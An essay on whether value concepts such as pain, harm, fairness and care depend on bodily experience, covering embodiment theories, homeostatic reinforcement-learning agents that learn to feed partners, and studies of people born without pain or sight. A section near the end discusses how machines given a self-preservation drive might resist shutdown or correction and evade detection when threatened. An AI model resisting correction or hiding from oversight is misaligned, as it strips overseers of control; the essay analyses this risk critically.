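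A carer who once saw a patient panic in a lap belt may feel her stomach tighten when she reaches for another belt. Her colleague left the belt off his last patient, who then fell, and he may feel just as uneasy about leaving it off again. Somatic markers like these come from one person's experience, so they can favour the wrong choice. The theory predicts that a carer without markers could explain the rules on restraint perfectly well and still decide badly or take far too long to decide. It doesn't say that either carer would misunderstand "harm" without them.

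Damasio allowed for a shortcut in which the brain produces the pattern of a bodily state without changing the body. A person who has already built up markers may therefore need little input from the body when making a choice. Of these theories, Damasio's also comes closest to lived stakes, because the markers begin with outcomes that were good or bad for the organism. But those stakes explain only where the markers came from. A machine might be able to store similar warnings after being told which outcomes to avoid.

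### Part of the concept or a by-product

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes these theories as treating sensorimotor, emotional and social experience as part of what makes a word mean what it does. Much of the evidence for this is that bodily systems become active while people use concepts. In 2008 the psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza raised the possibility that this activity is only a by-product, as Trott describes for "kick". A dog trained to expect food after a bell salivates when it hears the bell, but nobody thinks it recognizes the bell by salivating. Similarly, someone who reads about a needle going into an eye may wince because they have already understood the sentence.

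Early activity in motor areas is only weak evidence that understanding depends on them. Signals spread through the brain so quickly that understanding could come first and still activate those areas within a fraction of a second.

In Mahon and Caramazza's view, a concept has an abstract core, and the body still matters because sensory and motor information fills out that core when people apply the concept to a particular case. The core of "harm" might be enough for the carer to know that immobilizing a man can harm him, while she uses her memory of a numb leg to decide what to check. Their view does not settle whether a person with only the core would do worse in unfamiliar cases. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of Embodiment* (Masson, 2015) introduced a later round of the dispute, in which the positions were further apart. Arthur Glenberg argued that thought is necessarily grounded in sensorimotor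 representations, while Mahon argued that symbolic thought is independent of them.

Defenders of embodiment reply with studies in which something disturbs the bodily system. Trott describes three:

- In a 2003 study, patients with movement problems after damage to the right frontal lobe were less accurate at recognizing action verbs as words. Patients with visual problems after damage at the back of the brain were less accurate with nouns for things people mainly see.
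- In 2005, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the brain's motor areas. Stimulating the arm area made people respond faster to arm words such as "pick" than to leg words such as "kick", and stimulating the leg area did the reverse.
- In 2013, people tried to remember action words while tapping their hands or feet. Hand tapping mostly interfered with arm words and foot tapping with leg words.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that motor activity is only a by-product of language processing and has no effect on it. But effects on speed or memory don't show that motor activity is necessary for understanding. The magnetic pulses made some responses faster, and none of the tasks tested whether people knew what "kick" means. Trott adds that most of this research concerns concrete concepts such as hammers and nails, rather than abstract ones such as truth and justice. A slower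 response to "kick" doesn't imply that a person would fail to see the harm in a lap belt.

Barsalou argues more generally that theories of abstract symbols can accommodate almost any finding after the fact, whereas a perceptual theory has to predict in advance that damage to a sensory system will disturb the concepts that rely on it. This criticism has some force, but evidence could also count against Mahon and Caramazza's view. If losing a bodily system regularly destroyed the corresponding concepts, an abstract core would have little left to explain.

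*Moving Thoughts*, a review, takes a position between the two camps on concepts of emotion. It links these concepts to systems for movement and for sensing the inner body, but argues that people draw on these systems flexibly, depending on the context. If so, a single test could easily mislead, because someone might need no bodily re-enactment to say that grief is worse than annoyance, but a good deal of it to guess what a grieving friend would find unbearable.

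### Feeling and reason in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers have a related dispute about whether moral concepts depend on feeling. David Hume, the best-known sentimentalist, argued in the eighteenth century that people who examine a wilful murder find only facts, motives and actions, and don't find its wrongness until they turn to their own feeling of disapproval. Jesse Prinz defends a modern version in which judging something wrong means being disposed to feel emotions such as anger or guilt about it. Prinz also thinks that emotions are perceptions of changes in one's own body, so his view ties moral judgment to interoception.

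A sentimentalist can admit that someone without these feelings might correctly label every murder "wrong", but would say that this person uses the word as Chalmers's Mary uses "red", by deferring to people who have the experience. Rationalists answer that people can give reasons why murder is wrong, and that anyone who understands those reasons understands the judgment. In Immanuel Kant's version, moral requirements apply to any rational being, whatever it feels.

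In 2002, Jeanette Kennett used evidence from autism to argue that moral concern can rest on a commitment to acting for good reasons rather than on empathy. If moral concern came from empathy, she argued, people with impaired empathy should lack it. Psychopaths seem to fit this prediction, but many autistic people do not. They may find it hard to tell what others are feeling and still care a great deal about treating them properly, and they sometimes work out explicit principles for doing so.

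The argument is stronger against the view that moral judgment requires empathy than against the view that it requires feeling. "Empathy" covers both working out what someone feels and being moved by it, and a person who finds the working out difficult can still be moved. An autistic woman who is horrified to learn that she has hurt a friend evidently has strong moral feelings. Prinz can accept the case too, because he doesn't think moral judgment requires empathy. Everyone in Kennett's comparison grew up in a body that can be hurt, so the comparison doesn't show what role reasons could play in a system that didn't.

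Even some rationalist arguments begin with the reasoner's own pain. Thomas Nagel argued in 1970 that when I am in pain, I regard it as a reason for someone to stop it. I can see that this reason doesn't depend on who I am, so I have to admit that other people's pain is a reason too. The argument uses reason to extend concern from one person to everyone, but it starts from a case that the reader knows from experience. A reasoner who had never suffered would have to accept that starting point on other people's word.

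### Knowing why pain is bad

Pain seems to be bad because of how it feels. If so, someone who has never felt it may know that it is bad without fully knowing why. Hume's theory of ideas supports a similar conclusion, because it holds that simple ideas are copies of experiences. He allowed an exception, though, because he thought someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably imagine the missing shade from its neighbours.

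Pain may also be partly understood through similar experiences. Some neurological patients report feeling pain but not minding it, which suggests that the sensation can occur without being bad. Perhaps pain is bad because the person who has it minds it and wants it to stop. People can learn what that is like from nausea, an unbearable itch or grief. On this account, a person who has never felt bodily pain lacks one sensation but knows the part that matters morally. A system that has never felt anything lacks both and has no similar experience to learn from.

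A system that has only been told that pain is bad because of how it feels can still judge some cases correctly. Suppose a drug paralyses a surgical patient without numbing him. He lies still with a calm face and feels every cut. Anyone who associates suffering with screams will miss his pain, but the system can work out that paralysis hides the pain without removing it. Second-hand knowledge is enough here because the question is only whether he is in pain. It might not be enough to decide how much relief would justify a dangerous dose of painkiller, since that depends on how bad the pain is compared with everything else the patient cares about. Even then, the patient's own account might be a better guide than the doctor's memory of a different pain.

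### What the theories predict

For each concept, the table applies the four theories to a person who lacks an experience that might matter for it. Most of these predictions are inferences from the theories, and the theorists might dispute some details.

| Concept and missing experience | Re-enactment | Bodily metaphor | Emotional learning | Somatic markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain: never having hurt | judges by wounds and winces | no clear prediction | learns the word with help from other feelings | knows the stove is hot but is careless with it |
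| Harm: never having hurt | overlooks harms with no outward sign | finds it odd to call slander a wound | little trouble if other distress is familiar | judges well when asked, chooses badly |
| Fairness: never having balanced or felt cheated | little trouble, since shares can be compared | trouble with "even" and "uneven" treatment | learns the word late, mostly from talk | spots a bad deal and accepts it anyway |
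| Care: never having felt comfort or affection | mistakes dutiful service for care | misses why care is "warm" and "close" | learns the word late, mostly from talk | knows what would help but is slow to give it |

Pain is the strongest case for needing a body because the word mainly refers to a feeling. Someone who relied on outward signs would do well at judging pain from burns and broken legs. They should have more trouble when pain occurs without injury, as in a migraine or a massage that hurts but that the customer enjoys, or when injury occurs without pain, as in a wound that a soldier doesn't notice until after the battle. Someone who thinks text is enough can reply that people write about all of these cases. So the best test would use two kinds of pain that are rarely described and ask which one people would pay more to avoid.

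If having a body matters for understanding harm, a system without one should make more errors when the harm is mainly in how something feels, such as being stuck in a chair too deep to climb out of, than when the loss can be counted, such as a stolen pension. Equal numbers of errors in both kinds of case would instead suggest a general weakness in reasoning.

Fairness is the weakest case because much of it can be written down without mentioning a body. One common standard is that shares should be proportional to claims. If person *i* has a claim of strength *c*<sub>*i*</sub> and receives a share *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, the division is fair by this standard when

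*x*<sub>1</sub> / *c*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> / *c*<sub>2</sub>

and so on for everyone involved. Suppose a carer has 60 minutes to divide between two patients. If their claims are equal, each gets 30 minutes. If one man's sore hip makes his claim twice as strong, he gets 40 and the other patient gets 20. A calculator can do this sum, but somebody has to decide that the hip doubles the claim. A person who underrates pain would divide the hour unfairly while understanding proportion perfectly well. The body can therefore affect judgments of fairness through harm, even if the concept of fairness doesn't depend on it.

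A sentimentalist would say that seeing unequal ratios as unfair takes something like resentment, as well as noticing that they are unequal. But Hume, himself a sentimentalist, thought that justice grew out of conventions people adopted because everyone benefited from them, and that moral feeling became attached to it afterwards. Someone who had only studied those conventions might have no objection to losing out.

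Care combines knowing what another person needs with being moved to provide it, and the theories disagree about which of these the body provides. Re-enactment mainly helps a carer know what someone needs, while somatic markers mainly help the carer choose what to do. Some researchers think the motive to care grows out of the carer's own vulnerability, which none of the four theories makes central. A carer who had never wanted comfort could still follow a good care plan, turning a man every two hours and bringing him water. The theories would make different predictions if he kept calling one night for a wife who died years ago and the plan didn't cover it. If care needs only knowledge of what people want, this carer should be able to work out something kind to do, but if it needs the memory of being comforted, the carer is more likely to do only what the plan lists.

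## Simulated agents with something to lose

Every human carer can be hurt and will die, so nobody can tell from watching carers whether vulnerability makes them care. Simulations avoid this problem because the programmer decides what an agent can lose and what it can sense. The simulations in this section grew out of a proposal for building robots.

### From fragile robots to empathy

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) first ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. A chess program tries to win because somebody designed it to, and nothing happens to it if it loses. Man and the neurologist Damasio, who developed the idea of somatic markers, propose giving machines the overriding goal that organisms have, which is to preserve themselves, and which organisms achieve through homeostasis. They would build the machines from soft materials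 and start by "introducing vulnerability" (quoted in ScienceAlert) instead of adding armour. They think a machine that regulated its own fragile condition could have an equivalent of feelings, and so might care about what it does.

In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable describes a machine that would treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would stabilize it. Some bad actions do this without any help from the designer. For example, a robot that drives into a wall damages itself. But leaving a patient in pain doesn't affect the robot unless someone has connected the patient's pain to the robot's variables.

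In 2023, Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others addressed this missing connection in *Science Robotics*. They argued that work on artificial empathy had concentrated on recognizing emotions and acting sympathetically, which sociopaths can also do, and had neglected being affected by what others feel. They wanted machines that are vulnerable and are also affected by other people's suffering. Damasio tells Crable that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself. But the comparison with sociopaths supports only the need to be affected by others' suffering, not the need for vulnerability. Human sociopaths are already vulnerable, since they have bodies that can be hurt and they fear consequences for themselves.

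### Five steps from self-maintenance to care

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore and colleagues go further, arguing that concern for others can grow out of vulnerability. An agent is part of its environment, in their sense, if events there can change how it senses, decides or moves. A chess program is almost entirely outside its environment, because no move on the board can impair its view of the pieces. A terminal state, such as death, is one the agent cannot leave. An agent has integrity as long as it can avoid terminal states. An animal that has swallowed a slow poison with no antidote has lost its integrity, even if it can still run.

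Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. In the simplest case, where every action has a certain result, the usual measure is

empowerment = log<sub>2</sub> *N*

where *N* is the number of different states the agent could reach within a given time. If we count only which room a robot is in, a robot that could get to any of eight rooms in the next minute has an empowerment of 3 bits. A robot locked in one room has log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0. So does any agent in a terminal state, because nothing it does makes a difference.

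With these terms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent in the physical world wears out and runs down, so it has to keep maintaining itself to avoid a terminal state.
2. It can't foresee every threat, so over a long period its best protection is to keep many options open. In other words, it should maximize its empowerment.
3. To do that, it needs a good model of what causes what, including how its own body and other agents work.
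4. Other agents can open up or close off its options, and agents that cooperate can usually achieve more than agents working alone. It therefore pays to keep others able to act.
5. An agent that is part of its environment has no fixed boundary around itself. It can come to treat other agents as part of itself if they are reliable and coordinate with it, and then looking after itself includes looking after them.

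They also expect such agents to generalize well because the agents need a causal model, and knowing why something works helps more in a new situation than an old habit does.

The benefits of cooperation give an agent a reason to look after useful partners, but this falls short of care. A dairy farmer keeps the herd healthy but sends a cow to slaughter when her milk dries up. Christov-Moore and colleagues limit the claim to agents that depend on one another enough, and they admit that an agent can gain in the short term by restricting others. The old man on the ward can do almost nothing to widen a care robot's options, so the robot's care for him would have to come from treating him as part of itself.

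That last step is the weakest. It makes concern depend on reliability and coordination, which dementia takes away. It also doesn't distinguish a companion from a tool, because a surgeon's instruments are reliable extensions of the surgeon, who maintains them and replaces them when they wear out. Christov-Moore and colleagues even include other agents' "controllability" among the things worth preserving, but tight control makes people very predictable without amounting to care.

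Empowerment may be more useful for recognizing harm than for explaining care. A lap belt and an armchair too deep to climb out of both reduce the number of places the man can reach. A system that estimated his empowerment would therefore treat them as similar, without relying on screams or complaints. It would detect the ache in his hip only where the ache limited what he could do. The calculation concerns his options, so the system wouldn't obviously need a vulnerable body of its own to make it.

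Christov-Moore and colleagues cite a simulation in which an agent shared an environment with a pet. The agent maximized the variety of its future actions and states. It had no explicit goal of helping, but it gave up some of its own freedom of action to let the pet move about more. It did this when the states it represented included the pet's, because a more mobile pet then added to the variety it was maximizing. The helping seems to have resulted largely from the choice to include the pet's states.

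### Reward as relief

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns to maximize its total future reward. Designers usually attach rewards to outcomes in the world, such as points in a game. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin set out in 2011, rewards depend on changes in the agent's internal condition.

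Each internal variable *s*, such as energy, has a set point *s*\*, the value at which the agent is in good condition. The drive *D* measures how far the variable is from its set point, for example *D* = |*s* − *s*\*|. The reward is the fall in drive from one moment to the next:

*r*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *β*(*D*<sub>*t*</sub> − *D*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)

Here *β* is a positive constant that sets the scale. Suppose *β* is 1, the set point is 1.0 and a piece of food adds 0.1. An agent at 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1 for eating it. An agent already at 1.0 gets −0.1, because the food takes it past the set point. The same food is good or bad depending on the state of the agent's body, as it is for animals.

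In an invented example, two agents each have a set point of 1.0. One has food and is at 0.9, while its partner is at 0.3. Eating the food would raise the first agent's level by 0.1. Giving it away would lower that agent's level by 0.05 through effort and raise the partner's by 0.5. If the agent eats, its drive falls from 0.1 to 0, for a reward of 0.10. If it gives, its drive rises to 0.15, for a reward of −0.05. The agent therefore eats, even when shown that its partner is at 0.3, because that information changes neither reward.

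Now let the partner's drive count towards the agent's own with a weight *w*:

*D* = *D*<sub>agent</sub> + *w* *D*<sub>partner</sub>

Giving reduces the partner's drive from 0.7 to 0.2, so it is now worth −0.05 + 0.5*w*, where *w* is the weight on the partner's drive. Eating is still worth 0.10. At a weight of 0.5, giving is worth 0.20, so the agent gives. The two actions are worth the same at a weight of 0.3, and above that the agent gives. A negative weight would reward the agent for its partner's hunger, and the same information about the partner would then help the agent starve the partner.

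### Feeding a partner

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether agents that learn from such rewards start to help each other. They compared four conditions and used a weight of 0.5 in those where the partner's drive counted.

| Condition | Agent receives its partner's energy level | Partner's drive counts towards its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
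| Cognitive empathy | yes | no |
| Affective empathy | no | yes |
| Full empathy | yes | yes |

The simplest environment imitates Frans de Waal's experiments with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey with food would share it through a mesh with a neighbour who had none. Each simulated agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a one-in-ten chance of becoming low, and only food restores it. One agent, the possessor, can eat or pass food to its partner, which can do nothing. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

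Eating is always best for an uncoupled possessor. In this environment the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so the possessor loses about 2.94 if its energy drops. If it passes the food when its energy is high, it has a one-in-ten chance of that loss, or 0.29 on average, and gains nothing. A coupled possessor gains half of 2.94, or 1.47, by feeding a hungry partner, which easily outweighs the risk. If both are hungry, eating brings the greater immediate reward.

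Yoshida and Man trained 20 possessors in each condition. The uncoupled ones rarely passed food, so runs stayed short, and receiving the partner's energy level made little difference. With coupling, both agents stayed alive much longer. Coupled possessors that didn't receive the partner's energy level passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Those that did receive it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low.

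In the next environment, the possessor has to work harder to help. It moves along a row of five squares, with food at the right end and a trapped partner at the left. Both agents lose 0.003 units of energy per step, food restores 0.1, and the run ends if either agent's energy falls below −1 or rises above 1. To help, the possessor has to fetch food, carry it to the partner without eating it, and hand it over.

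In the third environment, both agents move around a field and can feed each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and rare accidents can reduce a healthy agent to that level at once. An immobilized agent loses 0.001 energy per step and dies at −1, so its partner has about 300 steps to bring it food. Of the three environments, only this one makes it harder for an agent in poor condition to look after itself, which is how Yoshida and Man define vulnerability. In both mobile environments, agents learned to help only when Yoshida and Man coupled them. In one recorded case, a coupled agent collected a pellet and took it to its immobilized partner, which could then move again.

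The field is a poor test of whether mutual dependence leads to care, even though either agent may one day need rescuing. Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument is about agents that plan far ahead, and these agents had little reason to do so. Each further step into the future reduced a reward's weight by 1%, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. An agent could expect its own next accident only after about 2,000 steps. The reward formula also gave a well-fed agent no penalty when its partner's death ended the run, since its own drive had not risen.

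Still, every agent had an internal variable it could fail to keep within range, and in these tests such stakes alone did not produce care. The stakes were also fairly weak, since the program resets the environment after each failure.

The experiments don't show that stakes are necessary for care either, because Yoshida and Man didn't test an agent without them. Under their formula, such an agent would help more readily. If we remove the agent's own drive from the invented example and keep the weight at 0.5, eating is worth nothing and giving is worth 0.25. The agent would give at any weight above zero, because it would have no hunger of its own to reduce.

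Christov-Moore and colleagues treat these results as the most direct support for their account of care. The results show that an agent will help once its partner's condition is part of what it regulates. But Yoshida and Man built this coupling into the agents, whereas the argument was supposed to explain how it could develop. In an earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man drew the plainer conclusion that helping seems to require some motivation beyond an agent's own homeostasis.

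### Reading a partner's display

Outside a simulation, nobody can directly observe another's energy level, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent the equivalent of a face. A fixed network, identical in both agents, turned an agent's energy level into a display of five numbers that its partner could observe. The possessor used its own energy level and display to train a second network, a decoder, to infer energy from the display. It then applied the decoder to its partner's display.

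In the row of squares, they measured how many steps both agents survived on average, with 95% confidence intervals.

| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's display, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Decoded energy level, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and partner's display | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
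| Coupling and decoded energy level | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that started at its set point of 0 and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the uncoupled possessors did little better than neglect. Training the decoder clearly helped coupled possessors that also observed their partner. For those with coupling only, the intervals overlap too much to tell whether training helped. Unexpectedly, coupled possessors kept their partners alive longer than uncoupled ones did even with an untrained decoder, which gives arbitrary readings. Yoshida and Man suspect this has to do with energy being a continuous variable here, since it did not happen in the simplest environment.

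The decoder is a small working model of how an agent could learn about the condition of others from its own. It learns which displays go with which states in its own case, then applies the same pairings to others. Similarly, the hypothesis of shared representations proposes that people use some of the same brain processes to feel a state and to recognize it in others. In the simulation, the agent's knowledge of others comes from its body, but its motive comes from the coupling.

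This method works only as far as the two bodies are alike. A robot that signals a low battery with a red light can't learn from its own light what a wince means. The method can fail even between people, because a carer who sits still when she is comfortable may mistake the old man's stillness for comfort. A decoder with no internal state of its own to consult could still learn what displays mean from other people's faces paired with their reports of how they felt.

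### Coupling or a reward for helping

Yoshida and Man added the partner's needs to what the agent was trying to reduce, so a sceptic will say that they simply rewarded it for helping. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tried to answer this with a simpler agent that plans ahead and scores each plan by the internal state it predicts the plan will lead to. The partner's shortfall adds to the agent's own distress, with a weight that Sanyal can vary, but the score has no separate term for the partner's welfare.

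In a one-step task, the agent starts with an energy level of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. Without coupling, the agent eats and ends at 0.79, while its partner ends at 0.19. The agent switches from eating to giving when the coupling weight reaches about 0.91, and at a weight of 0.95 they end at 0.54 and 0.44. In a longer task, the coupled agent carries food down a corridor and hands it over at step 9. When Sanyal cut the coupling or gave the agent the wrong partner's energy level, it stopped helping, although its planner and possible actions were the same.

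Sanyal concludes that coupling is more than a relabelled reward for helping. That is debatable, because combined distress, which includes the partner's shortfall, is one of the quantities that lower the score. The partner's need affects the decision less directly than it would through an explicit reward, but it still does so because Sanyal included it in the score. Sanyal also grants that the partner's state could not affect the uncoupled agent's choice. That agent's failure to help therefore resulted from the design and does not show whether observation could be enough in a richer system.

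Coupling can fail, which is the more informative result. When Sanyal made living and moving use more energy and changed how much energy food provided, no weight up to 1 led the agent to rescue its partner in time. An agent can have the right motive but lack the means to act on it, like a carer with too many patients. Sanyal does not describe any of this as empathy or consciousness.

### What self-preservation might cost

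A machine that tries to stay in working order has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Christov-Moore and colleagues' definitions make this problem worse, because they count a state as terminal if the agent can't get out of it on its own, even if someone outside could restore the agent. A shutdown would then count as terminal even if the operators planned to restart the machine the next morning.

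In *add feelings to ai to achieve general intelligence* (2019), the SelfAwarePatterns blogger explains that AI's lack of a survival instinct had been a reason not to worry much about it, and that adding one seems to invite the danger. The blogger quotes Man and Damasio's reply that such machines would not be a threat provided they could also know what others feel. Man's later experiments with Yoshida count against this reply as it stands, because the uncoupled agents had accurate information about their partner's condition and still let it starve.

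Coupling would strengthen the reply, but an agent would still weigh its partner's needs against its own. In the invented example, an agent with a weight of 0.2 takes its partner's hunger into account but still eats the food. A machine facing permanent shutdown would have much more to lose than a meal, so a weight large enough to make an agent share food might not be enough to make the machine accept correction. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown for bad behaviour could encourage it to avoid detection.

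Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge the risk but reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. They also expect agents that have experienced irreversible losses to become cautious about drastic actions. But whether a loss is irreversible depends on whose options we count. If the old man dies after a fall, he loses all of his options while the robot loses hardly any, and the reverse is true if the hospital scraps the robot.

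*Existential Indifference* (2026) argues for the opposite of an agent with something to lose. It proposes that a safe AI should place no value on its own survival. The AI should also be unable to consider its own existence when it works out how to achieve a goal, because otherwise it could still have a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes a task. The paper suggests that today's models most likely picked up self-preserving behaviour from human writing. If so, a system with no life to lose can learn from text to act as if it had one. It is not clear how a care robot that can't consider its own existence would plan to recharge before a night shift.

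Even a machine that accepted correction might have the wrong goals. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that an emotion belongs to an agent only if the agent has something at stake, but denies that stakes guarantee values compatible with ours. A robot whose electronics work best at 12 degrees would have a real stake in keeping a hospital ward cold, even if the patients needed it warmer. Zare also warns that stable emotional dispositions can serve domination or deception as well as kindness, so people still have to decide what the machine is for. Christov-Moore and colleagues answer that sharing our predicament would at least make a machine's motives easier to understand. That seems right, but an agent can be mortal and have motives we understand, as a tiger does, and still be dangerous to us.

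If having something to lose did give machines feelings, it would also expose them to harm. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger worries about creating a race of slaves. Zare thinks giving machines deep stakes would make questions about their moral status more urgent without answering them.

According to Zare, a system can have something at stake without a biological or robotic body if it faces a limit that it can't remove by producing text. A model can ignore or contradict a sentence saying that its battery is low, but an empty battery stops it whatever it writes. A fixed allowance of computing time could be a comparable limit for a software agent, if the allowance really ran out. Zare suggests comparing how such an agent plans when its allowance is running out with how it plans when a text only says that it is. A difference would show that the real limit affects how the agent works. To find out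 whether the limit also affects its value concepts, researchers would have to ask the agent in both conditions about harm to someone else, in cases where the text gives few clues.

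## People who lack pain, sight or concern for others

Researchers can't remove an experience such as hunger from a child, as they can from a simulated agent, but some people are born without an experience that a concept is thought to require, and others lose one through injury. If the concept depends on the experience, these people should have trouble understanding it, at least where they can't rely on what others have told them.

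### Never having felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare and dangerous inherited condition, have never felt ordinary bodily pain. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) quotes a report about a woman who often smelled her own burning flesh before she noticed she was hurt.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues tested how well people born unable to feel pain judge pain in others. Neurocritic (2006) describes the methods in *Misery and Empathy*. The study's twelve patients had thin nerve fibres that had failed to carry pain signals since birth. None of the patients grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked and pinched them or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees. The patients and a large control group then did three tasks.

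| Task | What participants had to go on | How patients compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the pain of imagined events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | a sentence | about the same |
| Judge pain from people's faces | an expression | about the same |
| Rate the pain in video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar | the accident alone, with no visible or audible sign of pain | lower and more variable ratings |

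Someone who has never felt pain could learn to do the first task by listening, because people say that they dread the dentist's drill and aren't much bothered by mosquito bites. Pained faces are also easy to learn to recognize, because a child sees many of them and hears what was wrong. In the clips, though, the gymnast's face is hidden and nobody screams, so the viewer has to infer the pain from the fall alone.

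The clips are therefore the closest thing to a human test of the claim that a learner without the right experience will misapply a concept in unfamiliar cases. As the claim predicts, the patients agreed with the controls in ordinary cases and disagreed with them when the usual signs were missing. The carer deciding about the lap belt is in a similar position.

The patients rated the imagined events on the same scale of 1 to 10 and matched the controls there, which suggests that they didn't simply use the scale differently. An effect of film itself is harder to rule out, because the clips differed from the sentences in lacking familiar cues as well as in being film. Written descriptions of equally unusual accidents would have helped to show which difference mattered.

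The study also didn't measure how much the gymnast was actually hurt. The patients found the clips less upsetting to watch than the controls did, and the controls' own wincing may have led them to overestimate the pain. The patients did worse if generalizing well means applying a concept as other people would, but if it means judging the amount of pain correctly, the study can't show which group did better.

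The patients also differed a good deal from one another. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy, the tendency to share others' feelings, saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents. The controls showed no such link, so the correlation probably doesn't just reflect empathic people giving higher ratings. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people can recognize pain in others without having felt it themselves, but that those who haven't felt it may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are lacking, unless they are empathic enough to compensate. With only twelve patients, a few unusual people could have produced much of the correlation.

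The results count against the view that a person who has never felt pain can't acquire the concept of pain at all. They don't refute it completely, because the patients mostly had to judge how much something hurts. No task required them to tell pain from other unpleasant feelings, or to explain why a painful massage may be welcome.

### Looking at pain in a scanner

Two brain regions, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, become active both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. This is the main evidence that people use shared representations for their own pain and other people's. People who have never felt pain have no experience of it to re-enact, so Danziger and two colleagues expected these regions to respond less in them. They also predicted that these patients would have to work out the other person's feelings, using midline brain regions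 that people use to take another's perspective (quoted in ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research*, 2009).

*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a brain-scanning study in which 13 patients who can't feel pain and 13 controls looked at injuries to parts of the body and at faces in pain. The insula and the cingulate region responded in both groups. The results fit the prediction about perspective taking better, because in the patients, but not in the controls, higher empathy scores went with more activity in midline regions during the scenes of injury.

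The first result weakens a common argument for shared representations. If these regions respond in people who have no bodily pain to re-enact, the same activity in other people is poor evidence of re-enactment. Danziger's team suggest that the regions respond to how upsetting a sight is. Grief and social exclusion also activate them, and Jarrett notes that the patients may have drawn on this emotional pain to empathize with bodily pain.

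One difference between the groups fits the older idea. In the controls, bodily arousal was higher when the insula and cingulate region were more active, but the patients showed no such link. So ordinary observers may involve their bodies in a way that the patients don't. The scans can't show whether this helps them judge pain, and it may simply be what being upset is like for someone who knows how a crushed finger feels.

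### Knowing about colour without seeing it

Researchers have been able to examine the concepts of people born blind in more detail than those of people born unable to feel pain, because far more people are born blind. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could teach a blind person what colour is. He suggested that a blind person might learn that marigolds are yellow and take "yellow" to be the name of their texture.

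Blind people can know a lot about colour and sight. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) describes earlier work with Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colour belongs to physical things and that only eyes can detect it. Blind adults know that orange is closer to red than to blue, that staring is intense and prolonged while peeking is brief, and that a flash differs from a glow. According to a summary of this research in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults make virtually indistinguishable judgments of similarity between words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse".

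According to the same summary, blind people's brains respond differently to "rainbow" and "freedom", which suggests that blind people don't know about rainbows in the same abstract way that everyone knows about freedom. Their brains also respond differently to "rainbow" and "rain", which a blind person can feel and hear. A concept learned without the relevant sense therefore seems to be neither an ordinary concrete concept nor an abstract one.

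Kim and colleagues tested whether blind people learn what things look like from what sighted people tell them. They gave 20 people who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They then calculated how often each group had put each pair of animals in the same pile, and correlated the two groups' figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

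They also measured how easy each feature is to put into words. Their index is high when sighted people describe a pile briefly and in the same terms as one another.

| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour. For shape and texture, more than 30% of blind participants gave answers that were indistinguishable from those of sighted people, but for colour none did. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour, since "grey" is much easier to say than how a bear's outline differs from a deer's.

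Kim and colleagues think blind people infer most of what they know about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. A person who learns that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers without hearing anyone describe a robin. Colour doesn't follow from kind in this way, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. When asked whether various animals have skin, scales, feathers or fur, half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Almost all sighted participants knew that hippos have bare skin. When asked whether a wolf, a gorilla or a bear differs most in shape from the other two, most sighted participants chose the wolf, while most blind participants chose the gorilla, which is the least closely related to the others. Inference was sometimes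 more accurate than observation. Most sighted participants said that sharks have skin, while 55% of blind participants correctly said that they have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

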